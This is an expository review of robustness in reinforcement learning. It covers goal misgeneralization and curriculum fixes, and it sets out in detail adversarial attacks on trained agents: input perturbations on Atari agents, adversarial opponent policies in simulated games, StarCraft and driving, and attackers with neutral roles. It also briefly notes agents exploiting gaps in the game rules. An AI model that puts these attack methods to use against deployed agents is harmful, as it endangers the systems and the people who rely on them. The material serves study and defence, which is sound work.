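Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier demonstrations. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with nothing else. They trained all agents with PPO and tested them on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training on a fixed mix began to produce the intended behaviour.

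| Grid world | Reward | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and achieved the proxy goal on the levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. The 2% share that largely corrected the CoinRun agents is therefore not a general threshold.

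The researchers compared this with two ways of selecting levels. PLR⊥ samples levels from the training mix and keeps those with the highest estimated regret, so that the agent practices on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also randomly edits the levels it has kept to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than their share of the mix would imply, and they prevented the failure at shares where ordinary training did not. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. However, each method has to find such levels before it can train on them more often, and the selectors could not do this when the mix contained none. In a further experiment, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization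 even then if its edits were able to move the cheese away from the corner.

Estimating regret was a more basic difficulty. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret requires knowing the optimal policy, so practical methods in complex environments use substitutes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level, minus its current average. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 but the agent has always got 0.2. The estimate is 0, although the true regret is 0.7, and the selector discards a level that the agent still needs to train on.

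The worst result was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. This is probably because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by chance and the estimate stays too low. When the researchers instead computed the best return for each maze with a graph algorithm, ACCEL worked in all three grid worlds, even when only 0.001% of the levels were distinguishing. This strongly supports the approach, but few real tasks have an algorithm for computing the best possible return.

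### Using test levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues took another approach to CoinRun, using an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then moved, mostly to the right, through 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no rewards and saved the images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

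A person could then look at an image that scored highly under each candidate and choose the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. In the final test it got the coin on 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that maximized the average of the two candidates, without the human choice, got it on 65.42%. The agent trained with the human choice also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

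The improvement is real, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues did not report a score for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, which would show how much room for improvement remained. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to examine.

Minimax regret requires a correct reward on the unusual levels. ACE can work without one, but it needs images from those levels and, for its best result, a person's choice. Both methods need access to the new kind of level before deployment, which the designers may not have if an opponent can create the situations the agent will face.

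## Training an opponent to defeat a fixed agent

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to search for situations in which a trained agent fails. Early attacks were simpler and edited the images the agent received. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command, then slightly changed each frame before it reached the network, without altering the game itself.

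### Editing the agent's input

Huang et al. adapted Goodfellow et al.'s method, which changes every pixel slightly to increase the network's error. A classifier's error is measured against each picture's correct label, but an Atari frame has no label for the correct action. Huang et al. therefore treated the agent's preferred action as correct, which is reasonable for a well-trained agent, and changed the pixels to make that action less likely.

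Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the frame as one would erase a change this small. An attacker therefore has to alter the numbers just before they enter the network.

Another version of the attack concentrated the same total change on a few pixels. In one Pong frame, the changed pixels formed a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For a given total change, this version usually reduced the agent's performance the most.

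All three training algorithms the researchers tested produced vulnerable agents, and agents trained with DQN were often the most vulnerable. An attacker without access to the victim's network could train its own agent on the same game, find changes that fooled that agent, and apply them to the victim. This was less effective, especially if the two agents had learned with different algorithms, but in most games it still lowered the victim's score significantly.

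An attacker can also learn by trial and error which changes to make. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that use a learned visual model of their environment, describes an existing method of this kind called PA-AD. The attacker is a policy that observes what the victim observes and outputs a change to it. Its reward at each step is the negative of the victim's reward, r, so over a game of T steps it tries to

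maximize E[ −(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) ]

while changing each input value by at most ε. It learns by the same policy gradient that trains ordinary agents.

An attacker who only plays against the victim usually can't edit its input. In an online game, that would require breaking into the game's server. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this would typically take professional hackers tens of thousands of hours, with no guarantee of success.

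Some attacks don't change the agent's input but still need control of the environment. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes some of a poker agent's legal actions before the agent chooses. In a version of Leduc, a small poker game used in research, this lowered the agent's average result from −0.13 to −1.89. Random removals lowered it to −0.89. Another player at the table couldn't carry out this attack, because players can only bet, call or fold.

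### Making the victim part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a game between two players, an adversary and a victim, and limit the adversary to the moves of an ordinary player. In state s, the adversary takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_v. The next state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v), and each player has its own reward.

If both players are learning, each one's best response keeps changing. Gleave and colleagues removed this difficulty by freezing the victim's network. The victim then chooses each action with a fixed probability, π_v(a_v | s), so the researchers could average over its choices:

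T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_v(a_v | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v)

The sum runs over all the victim's possible actions. The left side depends only on the state and the adversary's own action, so the victim is now part of the adversary's environment, like the built-in opponent in Atari Pong. The adversary's reward simplifies in the same way. The result is an ordinary single-agent problem, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary to maximize its expected return.

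When a victim has a memory that affects its actions, the state must include the contents of that memory. The adversary can't observe them, but agents often have to learn without seeing the complete state.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how an adversary can benefit from a fixed victim. Suppose the victim plays rock with a fixed probability of 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game on average, while rock earns −0.1 and scissors −0.2. The adversary's best policy is therefore to play paper every time. An opponent that could adapt would beat this policy by switching to scissors, but the victim's policy doesn't change.

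If the victim played each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium policy, no opponent could average more than 0. The adversary's gain of 0.3 is therefore the victim's exploitability. In a complicated game, training may not find the best opponent, so the adversary's result is only a lower bound on exploitability. If an attack fails, the victim may still have a weakness that training missed.

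*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same test in the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each trained policy and used PPO to train an exploiter against it. A policy trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the policies that had trained against other learning players, including those from methods that keep a population of opponents. But the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against the policies from every method, so none of them had reached an equilibrium.

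### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a victim that stays fixed and enough games against it to train an opponent. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights or activations, or knowledge of how the game's physics works. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

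The attacker in these experiments had a copy of the victim and a simulator to run it in. Other attackers may find it harder to get unlimited games. Someone who could play the victim only in a few public matches would not get enough practice to train an adversary from scratch. Training one is much easier if a company publishes its agent or lets people play it online without limit.

### Four simulated games

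Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play and released. These victims could beat a range of opponents, so they weren't adapted to just one training partner. The table lists the four games.

| Game | How the adversary wins | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner fails to reach the finish line | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker fails to score and the goalkeeper stays near the goal | 3 |
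| Sumo Humans | The victim falls and the adversary is still standing | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | 4 |

In the first two games, the adversary plays the blocker and the goalkeeper. In sumo, Bansal and colleagues had counted a match as a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues gave the win to the player still standing, so an adversary could win without contact. The victims' training was probably still relevant under the new rule, because it had penalized a draw as much as a loss.

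The adversaries learned with PPO and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. They got no extra reward for standing up or moving well. Each trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million steps that the victims trained for. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers also tried 100 random combinations of training settings on two of the games, so developing the attack took more computation than a single run.

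Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, each starting from a different random network, and tested the best one over 1,000 games. For comparison, they also tested the victims against the normal opponents that Bansal and colleagues had trained, an opponent that moved at random, and one that exerted no force.

The attack was most successful in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversarial blocker won 86% of its games and the normal blocker won 47%. A blocker could therefore gain 39 percentage points by changing its policy, so the runner and its training partner had not reached an equilibrium. The random blocker and the one that exerted no force each won less than 1% of their games.

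In Kick and Defend, the adversary also did better than the strongest normal goalkeeper against most victims. However, random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of their games, presumably because the kickers often missed on their own. A high win rate is therefore weaker evidence that the adversary caused the losses in this game than in You Shall Not Pass.

The adversaries in these two games never stand up. They win because the victim's policy makes poor choices when it observes them on the ground. The blocker hasn't learned to block, and a competent kicker would easily beat the goalkeeper.

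In Sumo Humans, an adversary that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim tried to tackle it and fell over in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the kneeling adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. In Sumo Ants, where the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs, the attack mostly failed.

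### An average adversary and the best one

Wu and colleagues repeated the attack on the runner in You Shall Not Pass, training eight adversaries from different starting points. The adversaries' average win rate levelled off just above 50%, far below the 86% reported by Gleave and colleagues. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of starting points, to which reinforcement learning is often very sensitive. Gleave and colleagues had also reported the best of five adversaries rather than an average.

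An attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best, so 86% is a fair estimate of how well this attack can work against the runner. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method is better should instead compare averages over many runs. By that measure, the original method's blockers were only slightly better than the normal blocker, although it is still remarkable that a blocker lying on the ground could match one trained to block.

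### Pushing the victim towards a different action

A reward for winning doesn't show the adversary how the victim makes decisions. Wu and colleagues tried to give the adversary more guidance by also rewarding it for changing the victim's actions. Their attacker can see all of the victim's observations and actions, but not the inside of its network.

From recorded games, the attacker trains two more networks. One predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The other imitates the victim's policy. Together they let the attacker estimate what the victim would have observed and done if the adversary had acted differently. Let o and a be the victim's actual next observation and action, and ô and â the predicted ones. The added term is

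D = ‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖

where each pair of bars means the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose one possible movement changes the observation by 0.1 and the victim's action by 0.7. Its D is 0.6. A more obvious movement that changes the observation by 1.0 and the action by 1.2 scores only 0.2. The adversary therefore looks for small movements that cause large reactions, much like someone designing a small change to an image.

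The training program maximizes the usual PPO objective plus λD. The weight λ is larger when the victim's action depends more on what the adversary is doing. The attacker estimates this dependence by calculating how sensitive its imitation of the victim is to each input, as in a saliency map.

The average win rate was about 60% in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 50% for the original method, and 100% in a simulated three-dimensional version of Pong, compared with 90%. The blocker's win rate stayed at about 50% with a constant λ and was about 40% with λ based on random saliency scores, which suggests that timing the extra term correctly matters. Replacing the imitation with the victim's real network made little difference.

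Wu and colleagues assume that a well-trained victim's usual action is close to the best one, so any large change to that action is likely to make the victim play worse. This assumption may not hold if the victim already plays badly in the positions the adversary creates. The Pong result is also hard to interpret, because an opponent can reach a 100% win rate by confusing the victim or by playing Pong better.

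### Games in which both players can lose

If a game is not zero-sum, an adversary can increase its own reward without reducing its opponent's. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, for example, players gather resources, build armies and fight. Designers often reward agents for collecting resources and killing enemies as well as for winning. Since both players can collect resources at the same time, an adversary that maximizes its own reward might build up its economy and leave the victim alone.

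Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the adversary's objective to the difference between the two players' expected returns:

maximize V_α − V_v

Here V_α is the adversary's expected return and V_v the victim's. Suppose a peaceful strategy would give the adversary a return of 10 and the victim 9, while constant raids would give them 7 and 1. The peaceful strategy scores higher under the original objective, 10 to 7, but the raids score higher under the new one, V_α − V_v, by 6 to 1. In a zero-sum game V_v equals −V_α, so the difference is 2V_α and the same policies maximise both objectives.

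The attacker has to know the victim's reward at each step, but not what the victim observes, because the victim is frozen and its expected return depends only on the state and on how the adversary plays. The attacker trains one network to estimate its own future reward and a second to estimate the victim's. It then reinforces actions that lead to more reward than expected for itself and less than expected for the victim. If the victim's rewards are hidden, an attacker might train in a version of the game where they are visible, then use the adversary elsewhere. Guo and colleagues found that their adversaries transferred to other victims to some extent.

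They also proved that an idealized form of their update never reduces the difference in returns. The algorithm they ran uses PPO-style approximations for parts of this update, so the guarantee may not hold exactly in practice.

The new objective made the largest difference in StarCraft II, where the adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the original method. In You Shall Not Pass, it won 74%, compared with 52%. It is less clear how much of the StarCraft result comes from a special weakness in the victim, because a strong player would also raid its opponent and the original adversary's objective suited the game poorly.

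In Sumo Ants, the new adversary rarely won, but it avoided losing in about 88% of games by jumping out of the ring. A game in this experiment counted as a draw if a player fell out of the ring without touching its opponent.

The rewards that Bansal and colleagues used for sumo may explain why it learned to do this. Each player gets −1,000 for a draw, so the difference between their rewards is 0. If the adversary loses, it gets −1,000 and the victim gets +1,000, a difference of −2,000. A draw is therefore much better than a loss under the new objective, whereas the original adversary received a negative reward for either. The ants' behaviour exploits a gap in the rules and doesn't require the victim to make a mistake.

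### Rewards written by a language model

The methods described so far use the same objective against every victim. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model GPT-4o write a separate reward function for each game. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four functions, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary with each. The model then compared the training records and started the next round from the best function, and four rounds were enough.

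Their method, ARCS, then identifies the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most. It does this by training a separate policy to minimize the victim's return by replacing a limited number of the victim's actions with random ones. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52% of games without replacements, 57% with replacements at random moments and 79% with replacements at the moments the policy chose. The adversary then trains further, with an extra reward at such moments for causing a large change in the victim's action through a small change in its observation. This extra reward is essentially the term that Wu and colleagues used.

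Once trained, the adversary affects the victim only by moving in the shared environment, but training it this way requires more access than the original attack. The attacker observes the victim's inputs and actions, and seems to need a copy of the victim whose actions it can override. The table gives the percentage of games in which each attack succeeded. Jiang and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, without the extra training at critical moments.

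| Environment | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | ARCS without critical moments | Full ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Driving, merging from a ramp | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Driving, leaving the highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Driving, another car cutting in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

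ARCS did best in every environment, and the extra training at critical moments also improved the older methods by 4 to 8 percentage points. But small differences between methods may not mean much. Jiang and colleagues measured a 68% win rate for the original method in Kick and Defend, while Guo and colleagues' tests imply 55%. ARCS's 85% in You Shall Not Pass also isn't directly comparable with the 86% that Gleave and colleagues got from the best of five adversaries.

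The reward that GPT-4o wrote for Sumo Humans helps explain the higher win rate in that game. It rewards the adversary for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, and it gives more weight to aggression as the adversary starts to win. Most of these behaviors are also part of good wrestling, so some of the improvement over the original method may come from ordinary skill, which the sparse reward for winning had been too weak to produce in 20 million steps.

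### Attackers that are not opponents

All of these adversaries compete directly with the victim. In a setting with many participants, such as a road, an attacker may have no role in the victim's task and may not know the victim's reward. Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained attackers for this situation in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In their StarCraft II experiments, the victims fight a computer-controlled army while the attackers control neutral units. In their driving simulation, the attackers control other cars.

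During a game, the neutral agents observe only their own surroundings. When it ends, they learn whether the victims completed their task and what state the victims are in. Peng and colleagues reward the neutral agents for damage to the victims and for delay, weighting the two by hand for each task.

Because the neutral agents see only part of the game, they can't calculate this reward at every step. The researchers therefore train a network with a memory, M, to estimate it from what the agents have observed. The network never receives a correct answer for a single step. It only has to make its estimates for a whole game add up to the total, R, that the researchers calculate once the result is known:

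error = [R − (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T)]²

If the total for a game is 10 and the estimates add up to 7, the squared error is 9, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Over many games, the network can learn which observations tend to come before a failure. The neutral agents then learn to maximize the estimated reward together, using a standard algorithm for training teams.

The table gives the share of games in which the victims succeeded.

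| Task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large walker against 30 small attackers | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

The estimated reward made training much faster in one of these games. With two neutral agents and eight marines on each side, training took about 2 million games, compared with 18 million for a traditional reward based on the victims' loss. The advantage disappeared on a harder StarCraft map, where attacks trained with either reward reduced the victims' win rate by about 90%. Adding more neutral agents generally made the attack stronger.

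These drops are large but difficult to explain, because they are measured against an undisturbed game. Extra units or cars can get in the way even if they move at random. An experiment with the same number of untrained neutral agents would show how much the learned behaviour contributes.

Another problem with using either this attack or ARCS in driving is that a crash, unlike the runner's falls in You Shall Not Pass, may reveal no fault in the victim. Even a perfect driver can't always avoid a car that swerves into it. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because an attacker may be able to exploit even the best possible policy in a task that depends on cooperation.

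## Why an opponent's strange behaviour makes an agent fail

The blocker that lies on the ground in You Shall Not Pass usually stops the runner without touching it. It might block well in a way that people don't notice, or the runner might fail against any behaviour it hasn't met before. The blocker might control so many of the runner's inputs that some combination is bound to make it fail. Or the runner might rely on cues that help against normal opponents but are easy to fake. More than one of these explanations could be true, and experiments that hide the opponent, replace it or change its body help distinguish them.

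### Hiding the opponent

Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner that couldn't see the blocker. They replaced the numbers describing the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical start of a game, and left the runner's network unchanged. The blocker could still physically get in the way. The table shows the share of games the blocker won.

| | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
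|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

Masking the opponent made the runner much worse against a normal blocker, because the runner could no longer dodge. Against the adversary, masking raised the runner's success rate from 14% to 99%. Hiding the adversary should not have helped the runner if the adversary won by skilful blocking or physical interference, so the adversary wins through what the runner observes. The trend was similar in the other games. The attack by Wu and colleagues also fits this conclusion, because it works best when it concentrates on the moments when the victim's action depends most on the adversary.

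The results form a cycle. The runner that sees its opponent narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversarial blocker, and the adversarial blocker beats the runner that sees. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors and finds it surprising because the real versions of these games have fairly stable rankings. Professional footballers, for example, reliably beat amateurs. The cycle also departs from ideal Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent never expects to do worse by receiving more information because it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

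### Opponents that are merely unfamiliar

Blockers that moved at random or exerted no force almost never stopped the runner. Such opponents also won less than 1% of games in Sumo, and did better only in Kick and Defend. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most victims can cope with unfamiliar observations that nobody has optimized against them.

The evidence is strongest in You Shall Not Pass because a blocker can lie on the ground without losing. In Sumo, a limp humanoid probably falls over and loses before its behaviour can have much effect. In Kick and Defend, limp goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games. Testing the kickers with no goalkeeper in view would show how often they miss anyway.

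In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave gave two more reasons to doubt that unfamiliarity is enough to make an agent fail. The random opponent looks much like the adversary to a person watching, but it doesn't have the same effect. The team that trained the victims had also pushed one of them with random forces, and it was quite robust to the pushes.

The same kind of control matters when the attacker takes over a member of the victim's own team. Peng and colleagues point out that the team may fail simply because it has lost an ally. In their experiments, making one member of a cooperative team act at random could severely increase the failure rate. A high failure rate under attack therefore doesn't show that the attacker's behaviour misled anyone.

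### Unusual activity inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked at whether the adversary produces unusual activations in the victim. They recorded 20,000 steps of play against each opponent and combined the outputs of two 64-unit layers into a list of 128 numbers, *h*, for each step. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations recorded against one normal opponent. This model describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds, in this case 20, and gives each new list of activations a probability density:

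p(h) = w₁N₁(h) + w₂N₂(h) + … + w₂₀N₂₀(h)

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread, and the weights w add up to 1. The logarithm of p(h), the log-likelihood, is low when the activations lie far from all the distributions. For a single one-dimensional distribution with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-likelihood is −0.9 at the centre and −5.4 at a distance of 3.

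The adversary produced the lowest log-likelihoods, followed closely by the random opponent. Other normal opponents produced log-likelihoods almost as high as those for held-out data from the opponent used to fit the model, except in Sumo Humans, where theirs were as low as the random opponent's. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations in Kick and Defend, the adversary's points were also separate from those of normal opponents, and more widely scattered than the random opponent's.

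The adversary causes unusual activations in the victim's network, but this doesn't establish why the victim loses. In You Shall Not Pass, a random blocker almost never wins, even though the activations it causes are nearly as unlikely as those caused by the adversary. The unusual activations could also be partly a result of failure. The runner observes its own joints as well as its opponent's, so once it starts to fall, its activations will be unusual whatever made it fall. Researchers could check this by measuring activations only in the steps before the runner loses its balance. A stronger test would be to move the activations back towards their normal range and see whether the runner stays up.

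An attack may also work when the opponent's behaviour is less unfamiliar than that of the blocker on the ground. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, trained attackers that only partly control the opponent. At each step, the opponent follows the adversarial policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise. In a simulated sumo game, these attackers won as often as unrestricted ones while causing a smaller shift in the states the players visited.

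Liu and colleagues also proved that the total difference between the two distributions of visited states is at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. This difference can never exceed 2, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if the attacker controls about 1% of the moves or fewer. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem that an attack can succeed without looking very strange.

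### How many inputs the adversary controls

Gleave and colleagues predicted that a victim would be easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its inputs, because the adversary then has more ways to combine them. They compared two versions of sumo. The adversary's joint positions supply 15 of the victim's inputs when the players are four-legged "ants" and 24 when they are humanoids. As predicted, the adversary won much less often in the ant version.

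The weighted-sum argument from image classifiers suggests why the number of inputs could matter. Suppose the victim's response is a weighted sum, each weight is 0.1 in size, and the adversary can change each input by 1. If every change pushes the response in the same direction, 24 inputs move it by 2.4. Random changes partly cancel and typically move it by only about 0.5, which would help explain why a random pose does so little. With the ant's 15 inputs, changes in the same direction move the response by 1.5 and random ones by about 0.4. In this simple model, the humanoid adversary can therefore move the response only 1.6 times as far as the ant can. That seems small for such a large difference in results, although a humanoid might fall once the push passes some threshold.

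The ants' bodies may explain more of the difference. Gleave acknowledged in the interview that ants are steadier, with four legs and a low centre of mass, while a humanoid has to keep balancing. Steadiness matters a great deal in a game that a player loses by falling. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a study of hidden behaviours that an opponent's moves can trigger, had a similar problem with its ants, which mostly stood still, leading to long games and many draws.

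The two games also differ in the rest of the observation. According to *PolicyCleanse*, an ant receives 122 numbers and controls 8 joint settings, while a humanoid receives 395 numbers and controls 17. Filan suggested matching an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim, which would reduce the number of the victim's inputs that the adversary controls without changing the victim's body. Gleave found the idea interesting, but his group had attacked only victims already trained by another team, whose games did not include this match.

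### An attack with two coordinates

Gleave also told Filan he suspected that the attack would be hard in a simple game where the adversary controlled only its horizontal and vertical position. Lim and Soh (2022) found in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such an attack can work.

In their game, a robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks around on the other side of a road. Neither can cross the road, so the human can't obstruct the robot. The robot observes the complete state, which consists of the positions of both players, both boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each player holds. It gets a reward of +1 for picking up a box, +2 for delivering it and −0.005 for every step, so its return cannot exceed 6.

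Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO alongside a human that moved at random. They trained three adversarial humans against each robot, rewarding them with the negative of the robot's reward. The robots earned close to the maximum with the random human, but their average returns fell by up to 126% against their adversaries. A drop of more than 100% means the robot lost more through the step penalty than it earned from the boxes. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map and the robot stopped moving.

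This result shows that an adversary doesn't need a complicated body or a victim with incomplete information. Lim and Soh didn't vary the number of inputs, so that number may still matter. But adding up many small effects can't be the main explanation here, because in the weighted-sum example two well-chosen changes move the response by 0.2, compared with about 0.14 for random ones.

The human's position does not affect the robot's task, so a robot that ignored it would be immune. Lim and Soh found that the weights connecting this position to the network's first layer did not shrink to zero during training. Song and colleagues similarly found that a simple linear policy stayed sensitive to irrelevant inputs. If those inputs vary little in training, the sensitivity may do no harm there, and the reward does little to remove it.

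The researchers then trained new robots with a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, so it covered more of the map. These robots earned average returns of at least 5.27 against every adversary. It isn't clear whether the adversaries had trained against the new robots or only the old ones. If they had trained only against the old ones, a new attack might still succeed. The first-layer weights for the human's position still weren't zero, so the robots may have learned to respond harmlessly to a wider range of positions, which Lim and Soh suggest but didn't test.

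Unfamiliarity therefore seems to matter, though it isn't sufficient. An adversary may need to find an input that training covered poorly and that the network also responds to badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) makes a similar conjecture about a Go program that ends its games too early.

### Useful features that are easy to manipulate

The robots' sensitivity to the human seems to have been a leftover from training, but a runner has good reason to respond to a blocker. The runner may have learned cues that predict a normal blocker's next move but that an adversary can fake. This idea comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which studied image classifiers.

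Suppose a classifier has to tell two kinds of picture apart, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is **robust** if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change, δ, to each picture:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is **non-robust**. For example, suppose one feature has an average of 0.9 and another has 0.3. If an attacker can lower each by 0.5, the averages become 0.4 and −0.2, so only the first is robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not discourage a model from using the second.

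To test whether classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed training pictures so that an existing network assigned each one a new class. They labelled the pictures with those new classes, so a picture that people would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a second network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. If the changes were meaningless noise, the second network should have learned almost nothing useful.

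On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the second network classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly when the new labels were random. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained information useful for classifying ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this also explains why one altered picture often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar features.

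Some adversarial examples work differently. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that manipulate useful features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular network. To tell them apart, they test whether an altered image also changes the outputs of similar networks trained from different random starts. Weak attacks on ordinary networks often relied on bugs, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated features.

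Bugs, the pictures designed to fool the attacked network but not the others, were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied mild random changes such as crops and small rotations, these pictures kept their false label only 3.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for pictures from a standard attack. The attacked network usually classified the changed bugs correctly again.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the runner relies on useful features that an opponent can manipulate. Their evidence is that after they retrained the runner against a mixture of adversarial and normal blockers, the normal blocker's win rate rose by about nine percentage points. The runner may have stopped using features that helped it against normal opponents. But this is weak evidence, because training on a new mixture of opponents could make the runner worse at its old task for other reasons.

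In the interview, Gleave described how such a feature might cause a fall. A kicker might learn that the direction a goalkeeper faces predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step to match. A goalkeeper that twists its limbs into an extreme position could then trigger an adjustment large enough to make the kicker lose its balance. He called this his best guess and said the mechanism was not well understood.

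### Sensitive directions shared between Atari games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for signs of non-robust features in Atari agents. Korkmaz found a small change to one frame that made an agent choose a different action, then added the same change to every frame of another game. If the agent's score falls sharply, but random noise of the same size has little effect, Korkmaz calls the change a high-sensitivity direction.

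The table gives the average loss over ten games, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action at every step. Korkmaz calculated the changes in two ways, one of which produces sparser changes.

| Game | Sparse change, from the same game | Sparse change, from a different game | Standard change, from a different game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
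| Bank Heist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A sparse change from a single frame harmed the agent throughout another playthrough of the same game. Many sparse changes also carried over to other games, but with the standard method, the changes did no more harm than random noise in three of the six games. How widely agents appear to share these directions therefore depends heavily on the method used to find them.

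The changes often pushed the agent towards one action. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the altered decisions went to the same action, and in James Bond 35% did. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that each direction corresponds to a feature the policy uses to choose that action. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on this interpretation by combining sensitive directions from many states into one.

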